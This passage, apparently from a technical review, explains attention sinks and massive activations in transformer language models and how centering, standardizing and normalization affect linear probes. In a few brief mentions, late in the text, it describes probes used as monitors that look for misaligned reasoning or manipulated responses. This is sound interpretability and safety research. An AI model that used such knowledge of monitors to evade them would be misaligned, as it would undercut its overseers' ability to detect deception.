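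They prove that as the value $x$ of that entry grows very large, the block's output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, this vector is almost exactly one column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, and the column's entries already have the pattern of a massive activation. To test this, they filled the input with random numbers and moved the largest one into position 894, which produced a massive activation of up to about 400 in the output. Moving the largest number into position 0 or 1742 had no such effect. They found a corresponding entry in each of the other five models, although in some the spike appears only when the entry is strongly negative.

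This experiment shows that a large value in one entry is enough to cause a spike, but not that the first token depends on that entry alone. When Mao and colleagues overwrote entry 894 at the first token of ordinary sentences, the token kept about 89% of the attention in the next layer for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero. The share fell to 46% only when they set the entry to −7.5 or lower. The rest of the first token's vector is apparently enough to trigger the spike unless the entry is strongly negative. The two accounts are also closer than they look, because both describe a quadratic response to one direction. In the newer account, that direction lines up with a single coordinate.

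The learned gains of RMSNorm also contribute to the spike. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3 4B, where the spike appears at layer 7. Most of the first token's vector norm lies in dimensions with high gains, so RMSNorm passes a much longer vector to the feed-forward block for this token than for the others. Most of the amplification then occurs in the feed-forward block.

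Other architectures form attention sinks through different mechanisms. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the smallest GPT-2 relies on its positional embeddings to form the sink. Tokens in the second half of a 40-token text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Replacing the first positional embedding with the second cut this to 2%, while erasing the identity of the first token left it at 56%. The first feed-forward block turns the positional embedding into massive activations, and a constant term that GPT-2 adds to its queries then gives higher attention scores to keys computed from those activations. Removing the constant term lowered the share to 25%. Llama models form sinks without this kind of positional embedding or the constant term.

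The quadratic feed-forward block isn't essential either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with purely linear feed-forward blocks and another with only attention blocks. Their largest activations were 688 and 637, compared with 3,818 for the standard design, and they grew over many layers instead of appearing at once. Sinks were more common in both models than in the standard one.

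### From the residual stream to the attention sink

The residual stream carries the massive values through the middle blocks, which change the affected dimensions by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the massive values by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues located the blocks in several models. Odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks, and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks.

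| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks that add the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In all six networks, the massive activations appear within the first fifth of the layers and last almost to the end. Researchers often train probes on middle layers, where the activations are present if the data include the first token. Comparing a middle layer with the last one then also means comparing data that contain massive activations with data that don't.

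The next block applies RMSNorm to these values before using them. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector has two large entries, 2,557 and −1,507, and a length of about 2,970. Ignoring the gain, RMSNorm scales these entries to 55 and −32 and makes the others small, so the result is close to a vector with two nonzero entries. The result also varies less than the raw vector, because RMSNorm removes any variation that the two values share. Each value's standard deviation is 5.5% of its mean, which suggests that they rise and fall together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that different tokens with massive activations have cosine similarities close to 1 after block 4, although their vectors differ before it.

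Almost identical inputs produce almost identical keys. In a head that forms a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens align more with this nearly fixed key than with one another's keys. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed that the scores between ordinary tokens are often negative, while the scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Because attention weights depend on the exponentials of the scores, a small gap has a large effect. If the sink has a score of 1 and 50 other tokens each have a score of −4, the sink receives $e^{1}/(e^{1}+50e^{-4})$, or about 75%, of the attention.

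The most common measure of how widespread first-token attention sinks are is the sink rate, which comes from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). It is the fraction of all heads in a model that give the first token more than a set share of their attention on average, usually 30%. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raised the threshold to 80% and still found that 46% of heads met it in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

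### Which tokens are affected

Whether a token acquires massive activations depends far more on its position than on which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of the input. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of each model's tokens acquired massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did at later positions. The exceptions at the first position were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random initial values.

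Some later tokens are affected too, and which ones depends on the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted models into three groups:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| The first token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| The first token and the first period or line break | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
| The first token, punctuation and words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

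Dropping the first token removes all the massive activations from Llama 2 13B data but not from Mistral 7B data. In Mixtral, massive activations after the first token mostly occur near the beginning of a long text.

Periods and line breaks seem to acquire massive activations in much the same way as the first token, which can attend only to itself. Their embeddings align closely with the gains of RMSNorm, so they are unusually large after normalization, and many early heads then attend from the token to itself. A token that attends almost only to itself goes through nearly the same fixed matrix as the first token.

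The usual thresholds for massive activations, a magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median, can miss them in small models. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon et al., 2025) reports that the ratio of the largest value to the median in the Pythia models was 83 at 14 million parameters, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. The smallest model meets neither threshold even though it has the same isolated spikes. None of the models had massive activations before training, and the ratio was still rising in the middle layers of the larger ones when training ended. For a small model, a plot of the largest values at each layer is a better check than a fixed cut-off.

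### What happens when the values are changed

Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced only the massive activations, at the layer where they first appear, with either zero or their average value over 100 texts. They let the rest of the model run as usual.

| Model and replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B, set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
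| Llama 2 7B, set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to the average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. The model therefore depends on the massive activations being large, but not on how they vary from text to text. The paper calls them biases, like the constant $b$ in $Wx + b$. Replacing a value with its average removes only its variation and keeps its effect on scale, so this result is much clearer than those of the deletion experiments on outlier dimensions. In Llama 2, the massive activations also occur in different dimensions from the outlier dimensions, so we can infer little from it about outlier dimensions.

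Clipping or averaging the massive values should remove almost no information that a probe could use. Editing activations while the model is running requires more care, because setting these values to zero can destroy the model's output.

### Why sinks form, and designs without them

An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant to the head. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the BOS token otherwise. The BOS token's value vector has the smallest norm in the example, so attending to it adds very little to the residual stream and effectively turns the head off.

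Experiments that change the attention mechanism support this. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports training runs in which replacing softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to one reduced the sink rate from 18.2% to 0.4%, with a slightly lower loss. When the same function's weights had to add up to one, the rate was 30.2%. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, so that attention weight could go there instead. The massive activations disappeared without reducing performance. Adding a learned token at the start of the text did not remove them.

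Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models that differed in one design choice at a time:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with RMSNorm before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with QK normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Gated attention, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
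| Gated attention, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One gate per channel, same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Standard, trained only on positions after 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much the block can write into the residual stream. QK normalization is applied only to the queries and keys instead of the whole input to attention. Both changes shrink the massive activations but leave the sinks almost as common as before. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a factor that depends on the current token, so the model can switch the head off directly. This nearly eliminates both the massive activations and the sinks, though a gate that doesn't depend on the input doesn't help much.

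In the last row, the two effects separate in the other direction. With no training loss on the first 1,024 positions, sinks became much rarer, but the largest activation grew tenfold. A low sink rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the residual stream is free of extreme values, and a researcher planning a probe should check the activations directly.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help the model as a whole by limiting over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens too alike. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the BOS token. They also trained small models, with about 120 million parameters, which formed almost no sinks when trained on 128-token texts and many more when trained on longer ones. Over-mixing should be worst late in a long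 text, where there are more tokens to average, but the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained only on late positions formed the fewest sinks. Their models trained on all positions had similar sink rates whether the texts had at most 256 or 4,096 tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words when there is little context. The Gemma experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because removing a token that the model always had in training could disturb it in other ways.

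Most current models keep the standard behaviour. Mao and colleagues found massive activations in Ministral 3 3B, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama. The 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models have them too. GPT-OSS, which has a learned substitute for the sink, remains an exception. Some models alternate full attention with sliding-window attention, which limits each token to attending to a stretch of recent text. Peng and colleagues report that only the full-attention layers in those models form a sink at the first position.

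### Removing the BOS token

In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention sink survives when the BOS token is removed, as expected if the sink depends on position. Peng and colleagues measured a sink rate of 93.7% with BOS and 89.4% without it, and the difference came entirely from the first two layers. From the third layer on, the rate was 95.4% in both cases, because the first ordinary word had become the sink. In Mistral 7B, however, removing BOS cut the rate from 87.5% to 1.9%.

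Peng and colleagues attribute the contrast to sliding-window attention in Mistral's training, which would have put the first position out of sight for much of a text. The small models that Barbero and colleagues trained suggest a different explanation:

| How the model was trained | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS always in first position | 90.8% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
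| BOS at the start of each document, documents kept separate | 83.3% | 50.2% | 2.67 | 2.68 |

Neither of Barbero's models used a sliding window, yet the first lost its sink just as Mistral did. In the second setup, a training sequence can begin in the middle of a document, so the first token is sometimes an ordinary word and the model has to form a sink without BOS. Whether a model was trained on such sequences may matter more than its type of attention. Removing BOS also did much less harm to Mistral than to Barbero's first model. Mistral's loss was 2.39 without BOS and 2.44 with it, so it must have some other way to switch off heads.

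The effect of omitting BOS depends on the model. In Llama 3.1, the first real word of the text becomes the sink, and its vector looks like every other sink vector. In Mistral, the sink disappears and attention changes throughout the model. A probe trained on texts with BOS may fail on texts without it because the model processes them differently.

### What a sink token can contain

Researchers disagree about whether sink tokens hold only a constant or also store information about the text. In a model with a causal mask, a BOS token in first position holds only a constant. It starts from the same embedding every time and can attend only to itself, so at each layer its vector is the same for every text. A probe that reads this token therefore receives identical input for every example and gives the same output.

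An ordinary word in first position could in principle carry information about its own identity but not about the words that follow, and later blocks receive little of even that information. Shi and colleagues compared the first token's vector across different inputs to Qwen3 4B, which doesn't use a BOS token, and found that it pointed in almost the same direction each time once the spike had appeared. Peng and colleagues found the same for Llama 3.1 8B without BOS.

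The word's identity may remain in the residual stream despite the high similarity. Two vectors that share entries of 2,557 and −1,507 have a cosine similarity close to 1 almost regardless of their other 4,094 entries. The model also has to predict the second word from the first, and it cancels the massive values just before that prediction, so the smaller entries probably keep some information about the word throughout. A probe on raw vectors could detect this information if it rescaled each dimension.

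Unlike the first token, later sinks can attend to the tokens before them under the causal mask. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that models use these later sinks to label parts of a text, in a process called "catch, tag, and release". A sink first attracts the attention of a group of tokens. Attention then adds the sink's value vector to each of them, which gives the group a common tag. The tag stays with the tokens in the residual stream, where later layers can use it to treat them as a group.

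The evidence comes mainly from Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. In one head of layer 3, a prompt produced two sinks. When the researchers plotted the head's output along its main principal directions, the tokens clustered by which sink they had attended to, and similar clusters were still visible at layer 17. The researchers also prove that a small two-layer transformer can average the numbers after a separator by tagging them in this way. Finally, they compressed Phi-3 Medium with three methods. The version compressed with the method designed to preserve the structure behind the sinks gained the most from worked examples in the prompt. This last result is only weak support because the methods differ in other respects too.

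Even if the account is right, most of the information is in the tagged tokens. A sink with a constant value vector could still mark the tokens that attended to it, and a probe would find the tag in those tokens' vectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bias account is correct for the first token and that their own describes the later ones, so the two accounts are largely compatible.

The BOS token normally can't hold any information about the prompt. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changes this by lifting the mask for that token alone, at one layer, so that it can attend to the whole prompt while the model reads it. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, average accuracy on four benchmarks with images and text rose from 77.3% to 78.6% for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 72.7% to 73.9% for Gemma 3 12B. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs. They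 suggest that later tokens can use information at the sink position, but they are not evidence that an unmodified model stores any there, because the intervention put it there. The BOS token also attracted less attention once its vector depended on the prompt, as one would expect if a sink works best when it is constant.

Massive activations also appear in vision transformers, which have no causal mask. These models split an image into patches that can all attend to one another, and some add a few learned tokens called registers. In the largest version of Meta's image model DINOv2 with registers, Sun, Chen and colleagues found the massive activations in one of the four registers. They then replaced every register's vector, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This changed accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of four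 model sizes. The registers could have collected information about the image, but the classifier worked about as well without it.

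## Centering, standardizing and length-normalizing before a probe

Leaving out sink tokens removes most massive activations from a dataset, but its columns can still differ widely in scale. Before training a probe, researchers therefore often center the data, standardize it or scale each vector to length one. If dimension $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over the dataset, these operations turn an activation vector $x$ into

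$$x_j^{\text{centered}} = x_j-\mu_j, \qquad z_j = \frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad u = \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Centering shifts each column to a mean of zero, which removes a constant offset such as the 40 in the earlier examples. Standardization also gives every column a standard deviation of one. Length normalization, like RMSNorm, rescales each vector separately and does not put the columns on a common scale.

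### When rescaling changes a probe

Because standardization is reversible, a linear probe on standardized vectors can match the scores of any linear probe on raw vectors. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* that standardization therefore can't change whether two classes are linearly separable. Without a penalty, the loss of a logistic regression depends only on the scores, so standardization doesn't change its predictions either, provided that the classes overlap and the optimizer reaches the minimum.

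Length normalization has no such guarantee, because it divides each vector by its own length. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) become identical, so a probe can no longer recover a label that depends on length.

Most probes have an L2 penalty, stop training early, or have more dimensions than examples, which usually makes the classes separable. In each of these cases, the scale of the columns affects which solution the probe reaches.

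The effect of the penalty follows from a change of variables. Let $w_j$ be a weight on raw data and let $v_j = \sigma_j w_j$, which is how far the score moves when column $j$ changes by one standard deviation. The penalty on the raw weights is then

$$\tau\sum_j w_j^2 = \tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

For the same influence on the score, a column with a standard deviation of 100 has a penalty 10,000 times smaller than a column with a standard deviation of 1. If the data are standardized, the penalty becomes $\tau\sum_j v_j^2$, which treats all columns alike. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) standardize for this reason in *Grounding Probes*, arguing that the penalty otherwise barely restrains high-variance dimensions, regardless of how useful they are.

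An invented example with two features and 100 examples shows what this can do to accuracy. Feature 1 is always 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 90 examples. Feature 2 is always 100 or −100, and its sign matches the label in 60. Both match in 50 examples, only feature 1 in 40, and only feature 2 in 10. Each of these groups has equal numbers of positive and negative labels, so the features have mean zero and are uncorrelated. With a squared-error loss, averaged over the examples, the best weights have a simple formula:

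$$v_j = \frac{r_j}{1+\tau/\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $r_j$, the correlation between feature $j$ and the label, is 0.8 for feature 1 and 0.2 for feature 2. For standardized data, $\sigma_j$ is 1 for both features.

| Penalty $\tau$ | $v_1, v_2$ on raw data | Accuracy | $v_1, v_2$ on standardized data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | 90% | 0.80, 0.20 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.20 | 90% | 0.40, 0.10 | 90% |
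| 10 | 0.073, 0.200 | 60% | 0.073, 0.018 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.008, 0.198 | 60% | 0.008, 0.002 | 90% |

When the features disagree, the one with the larger $v_j$ decides the prediction. On raw data the penalty shrinks $v_1$ but barely changes $v_2$, so above a penalty strength of about 3 the probe follows the worse feature. Tuning $\tau$ on held-out data would avoid this.

Using an L2 penalty on raw data implicitly assumes that high-variance columns are more useful. That assumption is wrong here, but it would often have held in the fine-tuned models that Rudman and colleagues studied, where higher-variance dimensions also tended to classify better.

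If the data are separable, feature scale matters even with a tiny penalty. Suppose the training set contains only the 50 examples in which both features match the label. The smallest raw weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side are about 0.0001 and 0.01, so feature 2 supplies 99.99% of the score. On standardized data, each feature supplies half. Whitening also removes correlations between columns, which standardization ignores.

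### Slow or incomplete training

Differences in scale also make the loss hard to minimize by gradient descent. If the columns are uncorrelated, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and no penalty multiplies the error in each raw weight by $1-2\eta\sigma_j^2$ at every step. In the two-feature example, any learning rate above 0.0001 makes the weight of feature 2 diverge. At 0.00005, that weight is correct after one step, but the error for feature 1 shrinks by only 0.01% per step. Feature 2 would influence the probe more than feature 1 for almost 2,900 steps. After standardization, a learning rate of 0.5 makes both weights correct in one step.

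Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a strong penalty on raw weights. Adam reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It scales the update for each weight separately, so early in training it moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. The correct raw weights in the example are 0.8 and 0.002, so with a learning rate of 0.0004 the first takes about 2,000 steps to reach and the second about five.

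Theodoridis and colleagues standardized their activations mainly because the variances of individual dimensions differed substantially from layer to layer. An optimizer could then do worse at one layer than at another, even if both held the same information. They also observe that most earlier probing work, including Alain and Bengio's, used raw activations.

Incomplete probe training may have affected a comparison of models of brain recordings. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, re-examined a claim that adapting such models to a new dataset greatly improves seizure detection. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With linear probes trained on raw features for 10 epochs (passes through the data), adaptation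 seemed to improve one model, BIOT, by 1.9 to 9.2 points. BIOT's gains shrank when they used the same probe search for the adapted and original models, covering 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with up to 500 epochs, on both raw and standardized features. Most of the improvement originally claimed had other causes, including software that adapted a randomly initialized network by default, but part of the remaining gain seems to have come from how the probes were trained.

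### What standardizing can inflate or hide

Standardization multiplies a column with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100, whether it holds a faint signal or only noise. In 100 examples, a column unrelated to the label will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.1 with it. After standardization, the probe gives that column about one eighth of the weight it gives feature 1. With 64 such columns, their combined noise in a new example's score would be roughly as large as feature 1's contribution. On raw data, the penalty would have suppressed all 64 columns.

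A column that is constant except for rounding errors is the extreme case. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) drops any column whose range is below $10^{-12}$ times the larger of 1 and its largest absolute value. This removes columns that are constant in practice, but keeps those that vary slightly and carry no useful information for the probe.

Standardizing also doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes to detect unsupported claims in 15,090 responses written by language models. A second model read each response, and the probes used that model's activations, averaged over the response tokens. All the probes in the table used standardized data, and the ranges cover four models with 2,048 to 5,120 dimensions.

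| Probe | AUROC on test data |
|---|---|
| All dimensions, default penalty | 0.786–0.851 |
| First 512 principal directions, default penalty | 0.879–0.894 |
| All dimensions, tuned penalty | 0.886–0.900 |

With all dimensions and the default penalty, one probe reached 0.9995 on its training data, so it had nearly memorized that data. Tuning the penalty fixed this overfitting about as well as keeping only 512 directions.

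The right penalty $\tau$ also depends on the scaling. Multiplying every column by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by 100. If a researcher compares raw and standardized data at a single value of $\tau$, the two versions differ in both the balance between columns and the effective strength of the penalty. Tuning $\tau$ separately for each version is fairer.

Standardization can also make a useful column harder for a probe to use if the data include a sink token. In the invented layer with 1,000 tokens, one massive activation of 2,000 raised a column's variance from 1 to about 4,000, and so its standard deviation to about 63. After standardization, ordinary values of 1 and −1 are only 0.03 apart, and the probe incurs about 4,000 times as much penalty as before for using that difference. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) clips standardized features to within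 five standard deviations, which would limit the extreme value but leave the ordinary values close together. To prevent this, the researcher has to drop the sink token, or clip its values, before computing $\sigma_j$.

### Raw and standardized features compared

The clearest direct comparisons come from image models. In *Wrong Organ, Right Physics* (2026), a study of tuberculosis screening from lung ultrasound, standardizing the features before the classifier improved results for all 17 image encoders, by an average of 1.23 AUROC points (uncertainty interval 0.83 to 1.70). That is about half the gap between the best and worst encoders, so a comparison that standardized the features of only some encoders could easily rank them wrongly.

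The benefit of standardizing features before a probe depends on the model. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) tested adding batch normalization, which standardizes each feature dimension using the current batch of training examples, before a linear probe. It helped considerably with models whose features have no consistent scale, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, and made no difference with DINO. *Objectives Matter* (2023), a study of image models, added the same step to even out the size of features from different layers.

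Recent studies of language models more often give a reason for their choice of preprocessing than compare it with alternatives. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which looks for signs of misaligned reasoning in models that reason in activation vectors instead of words, standardizes the vectors so that a probe's accuracy depends on their geometry and not on differences in scale between dimensions. This distinction is partly a matter of definition, since the scale of the dimensions is itself part of the geometry, but standardization does ensure that a dimension gains no advantage from its scale alone.

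*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses standardized features for its probes of whether an answer is correct, and raw features for its ranking probes, which compare two candidate answers, $A$ and $B$, using the score $w^\top(h_A-h_B)$. Centering could not have changed this score, because the mean cancels in the subtraction. Standardizing could have changed it, because the researchers trained the ranking probes for only 60 steps.

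### Raw vectors, unit-length vectors and lengths

Aparin and Gaintseva's test of whether a vector's length matters is the most detailed comparison for language models. Each cell below gives the percent accuracy on raw vectors, unit-length vectors and length alone. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB contain positive and negative film reviews, and CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic comments.

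| Model | TruthfulQA | SST-2 | CivilComments | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 81.6 / 81.1 / 53.8 | 92.5 / 92.4 / 53.4 | 84.0 / 83.9 / 53.1 | 88.5 / 88.4 / 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 / 80.6 / 51.5 | 92.8 / 93.0 / 49.7 | 84.0 / 84.0 / 56.8 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 86.0 / 85.5 / 50.5 | 92.0 / 92.5 / 45.2 | 83.9 / 84.5 / 47.1 | 91.2 / 91.0 / 52.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 73.6 / 74.0 / 56.2 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 51.0 | 78.6 / 78.4 / 48.1 | 83.6 / 83.8 / 51.0 |
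| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 70.1 / 70.1 / 57.9 | 91.5 / 91.4 / 51.0 | 80.6 / 80.2 / 52.9 | 87.3 / 86.9 / 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 66.2 / 66.5 / 56.1 | 87.5 / 87.5 / 52.9 | 76.1 / 76.5 / 54.6 | 79.5 / 79.9 / 55.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 57.6 / 58.4 / 51.7 | 71.6 / 71.0 / 48.8 | 65.9 / 65.0 / 46.6 | 75.4 / 74.5 / 51.1 |

Accuracy averaged 81.4% whether the vectors were raw or unit-length, and 51.9% with lengths alone. Length normalization never changed a result by more than 0.9 points.

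For the Llama and Qwen models, this may be partly because the vector lengths hardly varied. At the last token of the prompt, their standard deviation was only 6% to 9% of the mean. If the probes read that token, as seems likely, length normalization divided every vector by nearly the same number. Gemma is the better test because the figure there was 53%, and its differences also stayed below one point. But Gemma's probes were also the least accurate, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

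The lengths varied far more over all prompt tokens, by 100% in Gemma and 479% in Qwen2.5 7B, largely because of the extreme vectors at the first positions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about probes that include sink tokens. Length normalization would stop a sink token's vector from outweighing the others by its size, but the few dimensions with massive activations would still account for nearly all of its length.

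*Wrong Organ, Right Physics* found that layer normalization, which normalizes each image's features separately, did 0.35 points worse than raw features, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Like length normalization, it does not equalize the scales of the feature columns, which may be why it produced none of the gain that standardization did.

### Centering within groups

Sometimes the largest difference in a dataset is one that the researcher wants the probe to ignore. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, ran into this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a truth direction without using labels. They turn each question into a pair of statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's probabilities that the two statements are true,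 the loss for the pair is

$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, and the second when the probe is confident. A probe that merely detects the word "Yes" satisfies both terms perfectly. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalize the "Yes" statements and the "No" statements separately, so that they no longer form two clusters. In the version that Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, describe, each group has its own mean and standard deviation:

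$$\tilde x^+ = \frac{x^+-\mu^+}{\sigma^+}, \qquad \tilde x^- = \frac{x^--\mu^-}{\sigma^-}$$

Other distractions can survive this step. Suppose half of the prompts end in "banana" and half in "shed". Subtracting the two vectors in a pair should cancel the word itself, since it appears in both statements. But the model may also represent combinations of the word and the answer, which adds $\Delta_1$ to the difference in the "banana" pairs and $\Delta_2$ in the "shed" pairs. Centering over the whole dataset subtracts the average, $(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)/2$, which leaves $(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)/2$ in the "banana" pairs and its negative in the "shed" pairs. An unsupervised probe can easily learn this difference instead of truth.

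Laurito and colleagues therefore center within clusters. They average the two vectors of each pair, cluster these averages, and then normalize the "Yes" and "No" statements separately within each cluster. If the clusters match the two words, the leftover term is zero. Because the clustering uses averages of opposite statements, it should not depend on which statement is true.

They tested this mainly on Mistral 7B, using CCS and a simpler method, CRC-TPC, which classifies by the direction of greatest variance in the pair differences. They used logistic regression trained on labels as an upper bound.

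| Distraction in the prompts | Method | Normalized over whole dataset | Normalized within clusters | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| A random word | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| A character's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| A character's stated opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| None | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| None | CRC-TPC | 66% | 66% | 81% |

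Normalizing within clusters helped most when the prompts contained a strong distraction and made almost no difference without one. It does not help a probe distinguish the model's knowledge from what a character in the prompt would say.

Group-wise centering can also remove the label if the label is unevenly spread across the groups. Suppose that true statements have the value $t$ along some direction and false ones $-t$, and that "Yes" is correct for a share $q$ of the questions. After centering (leaving aside the division by $\sigma$), the difference between the "Yes" and "No" statements is $4(1-q)t$ when "Yes" is correct and $-4qt$ when it is not. For $q = 0.5$, these differences are $2t$ and $-2t$. For $q = 0.9$, they are $0.4t$ and $-3.6t$, and their variance along the truth direction falls to 36% of its balanced value, so an unsupervised method has more difficulty finding the direction.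 If "Yes" is always correct, every difference is zero and centering has removed the label from the data. The same can happen within a cluster.

The same risk applies to a probe trained with labels when the groups are datasets or models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* trains probes to tell honest from manipulated examples across several models, and standardizes hidden activations separately for each model so that the probe can't use typical activation sizes to identify the model. Each model's mean and standard deviation are computed over both honest and manipulated examples, so standardizing can preserve the difference between them. If one model had supplied all the manipulated examples and another all the honest ones, standardizing would have removed the average difference that the probe needed.

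Scaling each class separately can leak the label, so a scaling step is safe only if the researcher could apply it without knowing the label. For example, a column of noise unrelated to the label might have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. In a small sample, the estimated standard deviations might be 1.0 for one class and 1.1 for the other. Dividing each class by its own estimate, without centering, moves the means to 40 and 36.4. A threshold between them then classifies about 97% of examples correctly, including test examples scaled the same way. A researcher can make this mistake by keeping honest and deceptive responses in separate files and fitting a scaler to each.

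### Fitting the scaler on the wrong data

The means and standard deviations are part of the trained probe, so they should be computed from the training data alone. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich, 2019) shows that rescaling features with statistics from the full dataset before splitting it can bias a regression's estimated performance in either direction, even though the rescaling uses no labels. The size of the bias depends on the problem, and the paper leaves open how much it matters in practice. It is probably small for a probe with thousands of well-behaved examples. It could be larger in a column with a massive activation, where including one test token can change $\sigma_j$ from 1 to 63.

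Cross-validation splits the data into several parts (folds) and tests on each in turn, so the scaler must be refit for each fold. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) do this for their probes of vision-language models in *Cosine Misleads*.

Another version of the error is to standardize the test data with their own mean. Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and average 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. With a threshold of zero, the probe is right 84% of the time. If 90% of the test examples are positive, their average score is 0.8, so subtracting the test mean has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.8. The probe then detects only 58% of the positives, and its accuracy falls to 62%. AUROC would not reveal the problem, because shifting every score by the same amount does not change their order.

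*Ulterior Motives* fits the scaler on the training set and applies it unchanged to the transfer set, which is the only option for a monitor that has to judge one response at a time. Refitting the scaler is most tempting when the test data come from a different source and their activations have shifted. With a fixed scaler, a drop in accuracy includes the effect of the shift, as it should if the probe will face such shifts in use.

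### Converting a direction back to raw coordinates

A probe trained on standardized data has weights for standardized columns. To use it on raw activations, a researcher has to divide each weight by that column's standard deviation and adjust the offset:

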